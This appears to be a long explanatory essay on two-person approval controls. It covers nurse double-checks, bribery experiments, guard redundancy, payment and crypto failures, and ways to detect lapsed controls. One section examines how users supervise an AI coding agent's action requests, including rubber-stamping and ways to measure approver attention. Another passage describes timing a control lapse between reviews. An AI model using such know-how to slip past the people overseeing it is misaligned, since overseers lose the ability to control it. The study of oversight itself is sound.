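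Westbrook, a health researcher at Macquarie University, led a study at a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016. Trained observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. Hospital policy required an independent check for 3,563 of those doses, so the nurses were not supposed to tell each other details of the medicine before or during the check. The observers recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who did not know how the dose had been checked then compared it with the patient's chart to look for errors.

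| Type of check, where policy required an independent one | Doses | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Anyone counting completed checks would have found over 90 percent compliance. The policy described the independent procedure step by step and included a flow chart, so vague instructions don't explain the result, although some nurses may not have read the policy.

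The double-checks had no measurable benefit. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without one. These rates are high partly because departures from hospital policy and manufacturers' instructions counted as errors. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double-check, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher. The comparison group was also small and not randomly assigned. The study therefore can't rule out a modest benefit from primed checks. It does show that the hospital was spending nurses' time on independent checks and almost never getting them. Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, which added up to about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital.

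Second checks had better results when they were optional. Policy did not require one for the other 1,577 doses, but nurses asked for one on 416 of them. Those 416 doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest, and the difference remained after adjustment. Only seven of the 416 checks were independent, so priming does not seem to make a second check worthless. Nurses who asked may have had a particular doubt and directed their colleague to it, or they may have been more careful anyway.

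### Testing independent checks

The Sydney study recorded only 36 independent checks among the doses that required one, too few to show whether such checks work. Westbrook's team tested this in a randomized simulation trial published in March 2026. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs through 41 two-hour sessions, preparing medicines in which the researchers had planted errors. Each pair used both single-checking and independent double-checking, in random order.

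| Nurses | Errors detected, single check | Errors detected, independent double-check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63.2% | 82.5% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |

Independent checking clearly helped experienced nurses. The apparent decline among newer nurses could easily be chance, but there was no sign of an improvement.

Even the overall gain was smaller than it would have been if the two nurses' misses had been unrelated. A single nurse missed about 34 percent of the errors. At that rate, two nurses with unrelated misses would both have missed about 11 percent, but the pairs missed 22 percent, probably because some errors were harder for everyone to catch.

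Reliance on the other checker also contributed. Newer nurses detected 26 percent more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. If they caught 73 percent alone, they caught about 58 percent when they knew a colleague would check after them. The second nurse had to make up that difference before the pair could do better than one nurse checking alone. Psychologists call this drop in effort social loafing. Westbrook writes that nurses were 10 percent less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs. This seems to refer to the drop in individual performance, since the pairs as a whole detected more.

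An earlier simulation, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), also found a benefit. Seven of 21 pairs who double-checked caught a planted error, compared with two of 22 pairs assigned to single-checking, though most pairs in both groups missed it. In some double-checking pairs, one nurse had doubts but the other wrongly reassured them, removing a suspicion that might have prevented the error.

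Checking the right step may not be enough either. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that a double-check could still have stopped, all of which reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses' double-check included the incorrect step and they still passed it.

Observers on a ward can see how a policy works when nurses are tired, interrupted and short of colleagues, but they can't easily separate the effect of a check from the reasons someone made or skipped it. In a simulation, researchers know where the errors are and can assign the type of check at random, so they can measure its effect directly. However, the participants know it is an exercise, and errors come up far more often than usual. The 2026 trial had 640 opportunities to detect an error in 1,160 doses, and someone who has just found several errors will probably look harder for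 the next one.

The trial shows that independent checks can help some nurses, but the Sydney study shows that a policy requiring such checks may hardly ever produce them. Nurses in the trial overwhelmingly said that independent double-checking was not feasible on a busy ward.

### How a second check loses its value

Studies of double-checking often don't make clear whether a recorded check was independent. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed 13 studies, of which only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. The review found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors.

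Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of why nurses follow or skip double-checking procedures. In one British children's hospital, nurses completed 11 of 15 checking steps at least 90 percent of the time, but independently checked the dose calculation in less than a third of cases. The calculation takes the most thought, and a second nurse can easily accept a colleague's answer without working it out again.

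Nurses also reported checking less when they knew the patient or the medicine well, and more when they had less confidence in their colleague. Junior nurses were reluctant to challenge senior ones. These habits suggest that a pair's checks may weaken over years of working well together, without any change to the policy or the record.

According to Zhao and colleagues, training, reminders and barcode systems have improved adherence in some studies, although the evaluations were few and inconsistent. Better adherence may not mean better checking, because staff reminded to obtain a second signature could get one from someone who has not made a separate judgement. Barcode scanning is more promising where it replaces part of the human check. In two Dutch hospitals, scanners and electronic records could complete five of the seven checking steps, leaving nurses fewer details to confirm by eye.

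Westbrook argues that hospitals should stop requiring most double-checks and let nurses decide when they need one. She cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped mandatory double-checks for high-risk medicines and monitored 4,417 children over 40 months without finding more errors or deaths. This supports her case, though a small increase in rare, serious errors could be hard to detect even in a group of that size. Her argument also depends on users being honest, because an employee planning a fraud will not ask for a second approval.

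### Two officials and one bribe

Two people who talk before deciding may also talk each other into dishonesty. *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested whether requiring two officials to agree would reduce bribery, using 192 participants in Munich. One player, acting as a briber, could send an official up to 12 units of money, which the experimenters tripled. The official could refuse or keep the money, and could then pay 4 units to do the briber a favour. The favour was worth 16 units to the briber and took 24 from other participants or from a donation to charity.

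In some sessions two officials decided together. Each first chose alone. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for one minute. If they disagreed after that, the honest choice took effect automatically, so either official could block the deal by holding out.

Corrupt deals succeeded 25 percent of the time with one official. With two officials, they succeeded 47 percent of the time when each received the full bribe and 42 percent when they had to share it. If each official had been willing a quarter of the time and they had decided independently, about 6 percent of deals would have succeeded.

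The officials' first choices help explain the increase. When each could receive the full bribe, both initially favoured the deal and then completed it in 24 percent of cases. If those first choices had been final, corruption would have been about as common as with one official. Another 23 percent of cases began in disagreement and ended in a corrupt deal. When the officials disagreed at first, they completed the deal 73 percent of the time with full bribes and 53 percent with shared ones.

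Schikora also classified 132 statements from the officials' messages. The officials argued for a strategy to get more money from the briber in 56 percent of the statements and mentioned the harm to others in only 12 percent. More than three-quarters of the arguments about harm were followed by an argument for profit, and most of those exchanges ended in corruption.

The participants played for small sums, kept the same partners for ten rounds and faced no investigation, so these percentages don't apply directly to a finance department. But the experiment is evidence against the usual assumption that two people are much less likely to misbehave than one. The officials chose separately and had a real veto, but they shared the profits and could discuss the decision. Many organizations also give approvers a common bonus and let them talk before they approve.

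In other bribery experiments, the effect of adding a second person depended on that person's role. Requiring two people on the briber's side to agree made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. *The behavioural foundations of international anti-bribery laws* (Alysandratos, Barr and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,506 people in nine countries, in which bribery fell substantially when a monitor might report and punish it. The games differed too much from Schikora's for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that someone who can report a deal is more useful than someone who has to be persuaded to join it.

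### When more guards mean less security

Adding people could reduce security if each person works less hard because others are present. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, made this argument about nuclear facilities in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after the September 11 attacks had led to calls for more guards.

Sagan gave three reasons why extra guards might backfire. One of the guards could be working for the attackers and disable the whole defence, which engineers call a common-mode error. Guards may shirk because they expect others to act. Managers may overcompensate by taking greater risks because they believe the facility is safer.

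In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agreed that guards affect one another's performance but showed how much the conclusion depends on the assumed rate of shirking.

In Sagan's example, one guard alone is 75 percent effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everybody's effectiveness. Bunn compared this with models in which each extra guard reduces everybody's effectiveness by 15 percent or 5 percent of its current value. If the guards' failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one of them acts effectively is:

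| Guards | Lose 15 points each time | Lose 15% each time | Lose 5% each time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | over 99% |

In Sagan's figures, the second guard still improves security, and the losses begin with the third. A pair would do worse than one person who is 75 percent effective only if shirking reduced each of them below 50 percent. This is reassuring for rules that require two approvals, but it depends on failures being unrelated. If the second person fails whenever the first does, even slight shirking makes the pair worse than one person working alone.

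Bunn also noted benefits that Sagan's figures omitted. A larger force can have enough people for a two-person rule on critical tasks, and one traitor among twenty guards can do less damage than one among five. Guards who think they can win are also more likely to stay and fight. There were no public data on the size of these effects, so Bunn recommended measuring them in exercises with mock attackers, though he recognized that guards shirk less when they know they are being tested.

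Other replies to Sagan were more strongly critical or supportive. *Redundancy and nuclear security* (Apostolakis, 2004) considered the discussion of redundancy of little relevance to nuclear security and preferred an approach based on assessing risk. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) used a computer simulation of a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms: common-mode errors could make the system backfire, and shirking made it less efficient and worsened the common-mode problem. A simulation can show that Sagan's mechanisms are consistent, but not how strong they are at a real facility.

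Sagan's argument is therefore a good reason to measure what an extra approver contributes. It is a weak reason to go back to one.

### Two people looking at the same thing

A second person may also add little if both people depend on the same source of information. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 48 students working alone and 48 pairs flew a simple flight simulator. A computer alerted them to events and gave instructions for responding. It missed six events, and six of its instructions were wrong. The students knew that the computer could be wrong and that their gauges and map were always right.

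Pairs did no better than individuals. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Neither displaying the word "verify" with each instruction nor telling participants in training that they must verify made a difference. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions followed to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but did not help participants notice events the computer missed.

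The second student in each pair also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. A second person with nothing else to do might have helped more, but approvers usually have other work too, and many now read a summary that software has prepared.

In another of Skitka's experiments, people with the computer's help missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with only 0.18 for people without it. Those without the computer had to watch the gauges themselves, so they did not all rely on the same faulty source.

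In August 2020, Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest. It also sent them almost $900 million of its own money. One employee entered the payment, another checked it and a third gave final approval, though none of them intended to send the extra money.

Citibank's software treated the transaction as a repayment of the whole loan unless staff redirected the principal to an internal account. This required entries in three fields, but all three people handling the transaction believed one was enough. The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the warning did not include the amount. Each person could have read the screen carefully and still approved the transaction, because all three misunderstood it in the same way. Citibank noticed the error the next day. Some lenders refused to return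 about $500 million, and the bank won in court only on appeal in 2022.

A fourth approver with the same training would probably have made the same mistake. Comparing the total about to leave the bank with the $7.8 million expected would have exposed the mistake at once, because that check did not depend on understanding the three fields.

In the February 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, attackers deliberately exploited the signers' reliance on shared evidence by tampering with the software they used to view transactions. The signers saw what looked like a routine transfer and approved it, but their signatures authorized a different transaction that gave the attackers control of the funds. Bybit lost about $1.5 billion, and the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

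The signers were different people with different keys, and enough of them signed. They needed at least one person to read the transaction through separate software that the attackers had not altered. Looking harder at the display or adding signers who used the same display would not have helped.

### Approving an AI agent's requests

People who use AI agents to write software receive many approval requests. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, normally requests approval before actions such as editing a file or running a command. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approve 93 percent of these requests.

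That figure may look like rubber-stamping, but it is compatible with perfect attention. Let h be the share of requests that deserve refusal, m the share of those that users approve anyway, and f the share of good requests that they refuse. The approval rate is then

(1 − h)(1 − f) + hm

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether a user is judging requests correctly. If 7 percent of requests deserve refusal, a user who gets every decision right will approve 93 percent. A user who refuses 7 percent at random, without reading any requests, will also approve 93 percent, but will let through 93 percent of the bad ones.

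Anthropic also found that people hand over more control as they gain experience. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. The increase in automatic approval could be complacency, but the interruptions suggest that experienced users may have switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

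That could be a sensible way to supervise routine programming, where people can undo most mistakes. It is less suitable for actions that do immediate damage, such as deleting a live database, because an interruption may come too late. People who keep using the tool may differ from those who give up, so the figures don't prove that experience changed anyone's behaviour.

Independent reviewers could provide better evidence by grading a sample of approved and refused requests without seeing the user's decisions, which would give estimates of h, m and f. Decision times would also help, since a user who approves a 400-line change in two seconds can't have read it. Slow decisions are harder to interpret because the user may have been doing something else. Seeded tests, in which someone plants a harmless request that users should refuse, would measure m directly.

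When two approvers review requests in turn, a sharp drop in refusals from the first to the second can mislead, because it is normal even when the second examines everything. Suppose 5 percent of requests are bad, each approver catches 80 percent of the bad ones they see, and their errors are unrelated. The first approver will refuse 4 percent of requests, but the second will refuse only about 0.8 percent of the rest, because the first has already removed most of the bad ones.

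To detect priming, an organization could hide the first approver's decision from the second approver for a random sample of requests. It could then compare how often the second approver refused requests that the first had passed, with and without knowing the first decision. If the refusal rate were 0.8 percent when the decision was hidden and 0.1 percent when it was visible, the second approver would probably be following the first. With refusals this rare, the comparison would need several thousand requests. A busy software company might collect that many in weeks, but a committee that approves ten large payments a year never would. The test would also not detect reliance, because the second approver would still know that somebody else was checking.

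## Finding a lapse that gives no signal

If an approver stops reading requests, or an engineer forgets to switch a rule back on, work carries on as usual, so someone has to look for the problem. Reliability engineers have the same difficulty with safety equipment that stands idle until an emergency. Operators soon know when a pump in constant use breaks, but a dead fire detector looks just like a working one. *Passive system*, a glossary entry from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), covers systems whose failures show up only in a test or when the system is needed, which for an approval rule is when a harmful request arrives.

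### How long a control stays down

Suppose a control lapses at random, λ times a year on average, and a test every T years finds every lapse. A lapse is equally likely to begin at any point between two tests, so its average detection delay is half the interval. The share of time for which the control is down is therefore about

λT / 2

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, interpret the probability of failure on demand (PFD) as both the average chance that a safety system cannot respond when needed and the average share of a test interval for which it is down.

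At one lapse every two years, λ is 0.5. With a quarterly review, T is 0.25 and the control is down 6.25 percent of the time, or about 23 days a year. A daily check cuts this to about 6 hours a year. These are long-run averages; most years have no lapse, and a lapse under quarterly review lasts about six and a half weeks. The formula overstates the downtime when tests are rare. For a yearly test it gives 91 days, while the exact figure is 78.

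If each lapse also takes three days to fix, repairs add a day and a half of downtime a year, six times as much as the delay from daily checking. An organization that already checks daily would gain more from faster repairs than from hourly checks.

The calculation assumes that lapses happen at random, but a dishonest administrator can choose when to cause one. Someone who knows the review dates could switch a rule off the day after one review and restore it the day before the next, and neither review would find anything wrong. Unannounced checks at irregular times make this much riskier for the administrator.

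### Tests that find only some lapses

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, divide faults into those a test can reveal and those it cannot. The second kind may stay hidden until someone needs the system or engineers completely renew it. For an approval rule, the nearest equivalent of renewal is a full review, in which people trace every route and every approver's authority from the beginning. If the routine test finds a fraction c of lapses, and a full review every L years finds the rest, the share of time down is about

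cλT / 2 + (1 − c)λL / 2

Suppose the same control has a daily check that finds 80 percent of lapses and a full review once a year. Lapses that the daily check can find leave the control lapsed for about 5 hours a year, and the others for about 18 days. The total is nearly as long as with a quarterly review that finds every lapse. Checking every hour would reduce it by less than 5 hours a year, whereas a daily check that found 90 percent of lapses would reduce it by 9 days. Without any full review, the lapses that the daily check misses accumulate, and after ten years there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is present.

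Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Testing and Maintenance*, mention that tests can miss faults because of poor procedures or because the conditions are too dangerous to reproduce, such as a fire to test the detectors on an offshore platform. A test may also cause a fault. Engineering slides from MIT OpenCourseWare include incorrect restoration to service among the harms of testing. For example, an engineer might exempt a folder from review to run a test and forget to remove the exemption, so a test should finish with a check that everything is back as it was.

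No single method finds every kind of lapse in an approval rule, but six together cover most of them.

| Method | Condition it mainly tests | Likely detection delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare settings with a baseline | Coverage | A day or less |
| Recompute the smallest controlling group | Separateness | Minutes after a change |
| Match actions to approvals | Coverage | A day or less |
| Plant requests that approvers should refuse | Examination and error independence | Weeks or months |
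| Study approvers' behaviour | Examination | Dozens of decisions |
| Enforce absence or rotation | Separateness and examination | Up to a year |

### Comparing settings with an approved baseline

COSO is a private-sector body that publishes a framework for internal control over financial reporting. In its introduction to monitoring, COSO warns that "unmonitored controls tend to deteriorate over time". Its *Guidance on Monitoring Internal Control Systems* (2009) describes how to prevent this. Evaluators start from a baseline, a well-supported understanding of how a control works and whether it is effective. They then look for changes, confirm that the organization handled each one properly, and set a new baseline. Even if they find no changes, they retest the control periodically.

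A program can do much of this daily for an approval rule. It compares the quorum, the list of approvers and the exemptions with an approved file and reports any difference. If an engineer turned off two-person review during a migration, the team would know by the next morning.

The comparison is reliable only if the baseline is correct. COSO gives three reasons why controls fail: the design or installation was faulty from the start, the surroundings changed but the design did not, or people began to operate the control differently. Only some failures of the third kind change a setting. If a team uses today's settings as the baseline, a rule that nobody ever switched on will pass every day. The comparison would also find no difference if the company bought the outside firm that supplies its second approver. It would miss the scratch-branch problem too, because managers had approved every change.

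### Recomputing who can act alone

Checking combinations of permissions calls for a program that works out what the settings allow. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) describes Zelkova, which Amazon Web Services uses to analyse access policies. Zelkova translates a policy into a logical formula and compares it with a boundary policy that sets the most anyone should be able to do. A solver can prove that the policy allows no request outside the boundary without trying every possible request, which would take far too long.

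The Zelkova paper gives the example of a policy for a university course folder that lets everybody read everything in it, except that students cannot read the exam answers. Any stranger can therefore read the answers, and students can read files such as the class roster, even though the policy may look careful. Zelkova answered 99 percent of questions within 160 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a company to repeat the analysis whenever a policy changes, as one AWS service does automatically.

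Zelkova analyses one policy at a time, which is not enough when authority passes through several. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a role called Ace that belongs to one account and requests a photo stored by another. The photo store's policy grants access to Ace's account but does not mention Ace. Ace's own policy allows Ace to read the photo. The store's policy alone seems to deny Ace access, but AWS grants the request because an account can pass its access on to its own roles. Barnett and colleagues built a tool that follows these delegations across policies. Amazon uses it to list everyone who can reach certain sensitive data and to check changes to organization-wide policies before they take effect.

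Both tools determine whether a particular party can do a particular thing. To find the smallest controlling group, a company would have to run that check for every person and every approval, then search for the fewest people who can satisfy the quorum. If it had repeated this process after every change, it would have seen the minimum fall from two to one on the day Priya joined the Month-End group.

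The method tests whether the parties are separate as far as the data allow, but a password on a sticky note or a manager's order to approve will not appear in any policy. Zelkova returns "unknown" if it cannot interpret a policy or runs out of time. A company that counts "unknown" as a pass would add another silent failure, because the policy would pass without being verified.

### Matching every action to its approvals

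An auditor who samples approved payments and confirms the signatures will never find a payment that had no approval. The auditor has to start from a list of actions that the people being audited cannot edit, and look for an approval for each one. At Punjab National Bank, an auditor would have noticed each missing ledger entry by starting from the SWIFT messages, but would have found nothing wrong by starting from the ledger.

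A system called in-toto does this for software. According to CNCF's *in-toto security self-assessment*, a project's owner writes a file listing the steps needed to produce a release, who may carry out each step, and how the output of one step feeds the next. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of it, and a program can later compare the records with the owner's file. *In-Toto* (Torres-Arias, Afzali and colleagues, 2019) assesses the system against 30 software supply-chain compromises that affected hundreds of millions of users. SLSA defines signed summaries for source code that let a release tool check a revision's standing before using it.

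Signed records help only if somebody checks them. CNCF describes an attack in which an altered software image did not match the published checksums, but nobody verified it. The attackers built a network of about a hundred hijacked machines within a couple of hours.

Matching each listed action to its approvals checks whether the action was approved, even if it took an unforeseen route, but not whether the approvals reflected real oversight. The in-toto specification assumes that no two developers will collude or be deceived into jointly introducing a vulnerability. Both withdrawals in the Ronin theft carried five valid signatures, so they would have matched.

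### Planting requests that should fail

Airports have long used seeded tests. Their X-ray machines occasionally insert a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the picture of a passenger's bag and record whether the security officer reports it. The officer learns the answer at once. The planted images also help to maintain performance, because people are worse at finding things they rarely see.

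Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The system added an image to 2.9 percent of bags. About 100 images per officer were enough to roughly separate stronger from weaker performers (a reliability of 0.7, where 1 would mean that chance had no effect on the differences between scores). For decisions that affect individuals, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 159 to 324 images per officer.

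They also compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Officers who did better on planted images also did better on the covert tests, and their odds of passing rose by nearly half for each standard deviation of improvement on the images. But officers found only 79 percent of the real items, a lower rate than for planted images. The planted images were therefore good for comparing officers but overstated how many real threats officers would catch.

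One suspected reason is that planted images can look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 officers examine 600 such images with and without the planted item. In about one image in six, the item lay at an odd angle to everything around it, which made it easier to spot. But the effect was small. They estimated that officers at the airport would miss 12.8 percent of planted items without this flaw, instead of 11.7 percent. Fake-looking images therefore probably explain only part of the gap, and the covert tests may have been harder.

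Officers' familiarity with the images may be a bigger problem. The average detection rate in Buser's data rose above 90 percent over the four years, so the scores distinguished less well between officers, and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. The data could not show whether detection rose because officers improved or because they came to recognize the images.

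A company can use seeded tests to check its software or its people. To test the software, someone tries to release a harmless payment with only one approval. To test whether the second approver examines invoices, someone submits one with an obvious fault, and the first approver cooperates by approving it. If the second approver approves it too, they probably relied on the first. The invoice should direct payment to a bank account the company owns, so that the company loses no money if the test fails.

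To test whether two approvers' errors are independent, both must see the same planted requests without learning each other's decisions. Suppose each misses 20 out of 200. If their errors were unrelated, they would miss about 2 of the same requests. If they miss the same 9, the correlation between their errors is close to 0.4.

Seeded tests can't reveal whether a control misses a kind of harm nobody thought to plant. People may also learn to spot the tests, or become careless once they have dealt with one. Buser and colleagues note that officers who see threats only as planted images may wrongly assume a bag is safe when the system reports that it planted nothing there. They therefore recommend keeping covert tests as well.

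### What a perfect score proves

Suppose an approver refuses every one of n planted requests. If their true chance of missing one is p, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still reasonably compatible with that score is the one that would produce it only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 100 tests without a miss, an organization can therefore be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is below about 3 percent. After 300 tests, the limit is about 1 percent. *Zero-Failure Reliability Demonstration* points out that a test with no failures can give only a limit on reliability, not an estimate. After 100 tests without a miss, for example, the true miss rate could be 2 percent or 0.02 percent.

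Measuring a miss rate with planted requests takes a long time for people who make few decisions. An approver who receives one planted request a month would have to catch every one for 25 years to show a miss rate below 1 percent. Pooling results mainly helps to estimate the group's average. If 30 approvers each pass 10 tests, the 300 results put an upper limit of about 1 percent on their average miss rate, but the limit for any one of them is still about 26 percent.

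The bound also assumes that the planted requests resemble real ones and that the approver's miss rate stays the same. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* distinguishes a constant chance of failure at each request from the share of time for which equipment is out of service. The 3/n bound concerns the first and λT/2 the second. A hundred clean results from last year therefore give little assurance about an approver who became overworked in January.

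Settings are simpler to test. If software accepts a payment with one approval today, it will normally accept the next such payment too, so one attempt on each route is enough. How soon someone repeats the test then determines how long a new lapse can go unnoticed.

### Watching how approvers behave

COSO's guidance describes a supervisor who watches for changes in how clerks enter orders. The supervisor reviews statistics such as orders per person and typing errors, observes some entries, and rechecks a sample. If the company adds a sales channel, the supervisor checks a larger share of that channel's orders for a while. The same routine works for approvals, with refusal rates and decision times as the statistics.

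Statistics mainly test whether approvers are examining requests, and they take little effort to gather because the approval system already holds the data. They reveal a problem sooner when an approver handles more requests. Suppose Omar normally refuses 4 percent of requests and then stops reading them. If he were still reading them, he would go 75 requests without a refusal about 5 percent of the time, so a run of that length is reasonable grounds for a closer look. That run takes a working week at 15 requests a day, but seven and a half years at ten requests a year.

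A normal refusal rate does not prove careful reading, and an honest approver may stop refusing because the requests have improved. Staff who know that managers watch decision times can open a request and wait before approving it. An odd statistic is safer to use as a reason to send the approver seeded tests, or to have someone reread their decisions, than as proof that they have stopped checking.

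### Making people take leave

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (2025) says banks should keep employees in sensitive positions away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. In the 1996 letter that introduced the guidance, the Federal Reserve explained that most frauds and embezzlements require the wrongdoer to be continually present. The wrongdoer has to answer the customer's questions and alter the next record before a colleague sees it.

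For the absence to work as a control, the bank must also cut off remote access and stop colleagues from carrying out the absent employee's instructions. Most importantly, another employee must do the work each day, because problems won't surface if the work waits for the absent employee to return. The absence should last long enough for pending transactions to clear. Small banks can rotate assignments instead, and any bank that grants an exception should document it and inform its auditors.

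Making an approver take leave without system access directly tests whether the approvals a rule requires come from different people. If Omar is on leave without access and his account approves a payment, somebody else can use his account. A replacement also takes a fresh look at requests that two regular approvers may have approved for years without much scrutiny.

The fraud at Punjab National Bank came to light only after Gokulnath Shetty retired and other officials handled the firms' requests for guarantees. Until then, staff had issued an average of about seven unrecorded guarantees a fortnight, so a real two-week absence, with an honest colleague handling every request, would have had a good chance of exposing the scheme years earlier. But the firms could have timed their requests around the leave, or a colleague who was in on the scheme could have covered for Shetty.

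Leave does little to reveal an approver who is honest but careless, unless the replacement also rereads some old decisions. It also doesn't reveal authority that nobody is using. To find that, an organization can suspend an old delegation for two weeks and see whether any work depends on it. If nobody complains, the organization can probably revoke it. At Ronin, suspending Sky Mavis's permission to sign for the Axie DAO would have interrupted nothing, because Sky Mavis no longer used it.

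### A public watch on blockchain upgrades

L2BEAT, a website that tracks networks built on the Ethereum blockchain, applies several of these methods in public. Many of these networks are rollups, which process transactions separately and post the results to Ethereum. Programs on Ethereum called smart contracts hold the users' money, and anyone who can replace those contracts may be able to take it. L2BEAT grades rollups from Stage 0, where a few parties have full control, to Stage 2, where code has full control. At Stage 1, a group called a Security Council can still intervene.

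Under L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework*, a council must have at least eight members, require 75 percent of them to agree, and make their names or pseudonyms public. If several signing addresses belong to one entity, L2BEAT counts them as one member and sets the threshold at the smallest number of entities that together control enough signatures.

Suppose a council has eight addresses and needs six signatures, but one company holds three of the addresses. The company needs only three other signers to act, so L2BEAT would treat the council as four out of six, and it would fail the requirements for both size and threshold. Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest* adds that at least 26 percent of members must come from outside the core team, so insiders can't reach 75 percent alone. Of the 136 projects that L2BEAT reviewed in 2025, eight had reached Stage 1 at the time of the Bankless report.

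Because these settings are on a public blockchain, a program can read them at any time. Radomski (2024) explains in *Discovery* how to use L2BEAT's tool for mapping and monitoring all of a project's contracts. One comparison published by L2BEAT shows a group's approval rule changing from four of nine signers to four of ten. This slightly weakens the rule if a requester can now ask one more person.

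A control's settings are easier to read than to understand. Arbitrum, one of the largest rollups, had two groups of signers, and the group with the higher threshold was supposed to stop bad upgrades by the other. According to a proposal on Goverland, a site for blockchain governance, the same twelve people sat in both groups. If seven of them agreed on a bad upgrade under the lower threshold, the remaining five were too few to stop it under the higher one, so the second group added no protection against those seven.

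High thresholds can also weaken a group whose job is to intervene. L2BEAT's *Stages update* gives the example of a network whose council needed 10 of its 13 members to reverse a fraudulent result. An attacker could prevent the reversal by bribing four members to do nothing, or just one if all 13 had to agree. L2BEAT had accepted this arrangement as Stage 1 in June 2024. In January 2025 it announced a stricter principle, under which an attacker must compromise at least 75 percent of the council to block withdrawals indefinitely or force through a false one. The principle took effect after a six-month grace period.

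Some projects then met the new rule in ways that L2BEAT had not intended. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* describes Starknet, where any three of twelve council members can take over if the normal operator stops processing transactions. In theory, users would be stuck only if ten members refused, but taking over requires substantial computing infrastructure, and nobody has specified how a blocked user would contact the council. A drill would reveal more than another reading of the contracts. L2BEAT proposed requiring the safeguards to work even if the council is permanently inactive. A counter-proposal was to put this requirement in Stage 2 and keep Stage 1 stable.

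L2BEAT also can't prove that two pseudonyms belong to different people. Chrome's engineers had the same difficulty with the owners of certificate logs. In *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (2025), Vitalik Buterin notes that council members could collude, or attackers could coerce or hack them all in the same way. He considers the requirement for outside members helpful but "far from perfect".

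Even so, this kind of monitoring can greatly shorten the detection delay. The dangerous settings at Drift Protocol had been in place for about five days when thieves exploited them. A daily comparison would probably have left four days to restore the waiting period, if someone with the authority to act had read the report.

### False alarms

A daily check has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it does so on one day in a hundred, and a real lapse occurs every two years, staff will see about seven false alarms for each real one. They may start closing the alarms unread, which would give the check the same weakness as a rubber-stamped approval.

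Better analysis removes some of these alarms. According to *Cloud resource protection via automated security property reasoning*, tools that look for suspicious patterns in the text of access policies both raise false alarms and miss real problems. A tool that works out what a policy permits can avoid many of both errors. Matching each change to an approved change request also clears many alarms, but it would clear the scratch-branch changes too.

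Behavioural statistics always produce some false alarms. If a company has 30 careful approvers like Omar and investigates anyone who goes 75 requests without a refusal, it will investigate one or two of them unnecessarily in each batch. Requiring a longer run reduces false alarms but also delays the discovery of someone who has stopped reading. Since the first response is only a few seeded tests, a company can probably tolerate several false alarms for each real case. It should require much stronger evidence before disciplining anyone.

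The response to an alarm should also be proportionate to the problem. Blocking all payments whenever a check fails would be safe, but after a few false alarms somebody would disable the check. For most settings, a message giving a named person a deadline is enough. Blocking makes sense when the program has proved that one person can release a payment alone.

### Checking the checker

A crashed monitoring program is hard to tell from one that has found nothing wrong, because neither sends alarms. Suppose the daily program from the earlier example stops working once a year on average, and people notice only at a quarterly inspection. Any lapse that occurs while the program is down goes undetected until that inspection. The control's expected downtime then rises from 6 hours to about 2 days a year.

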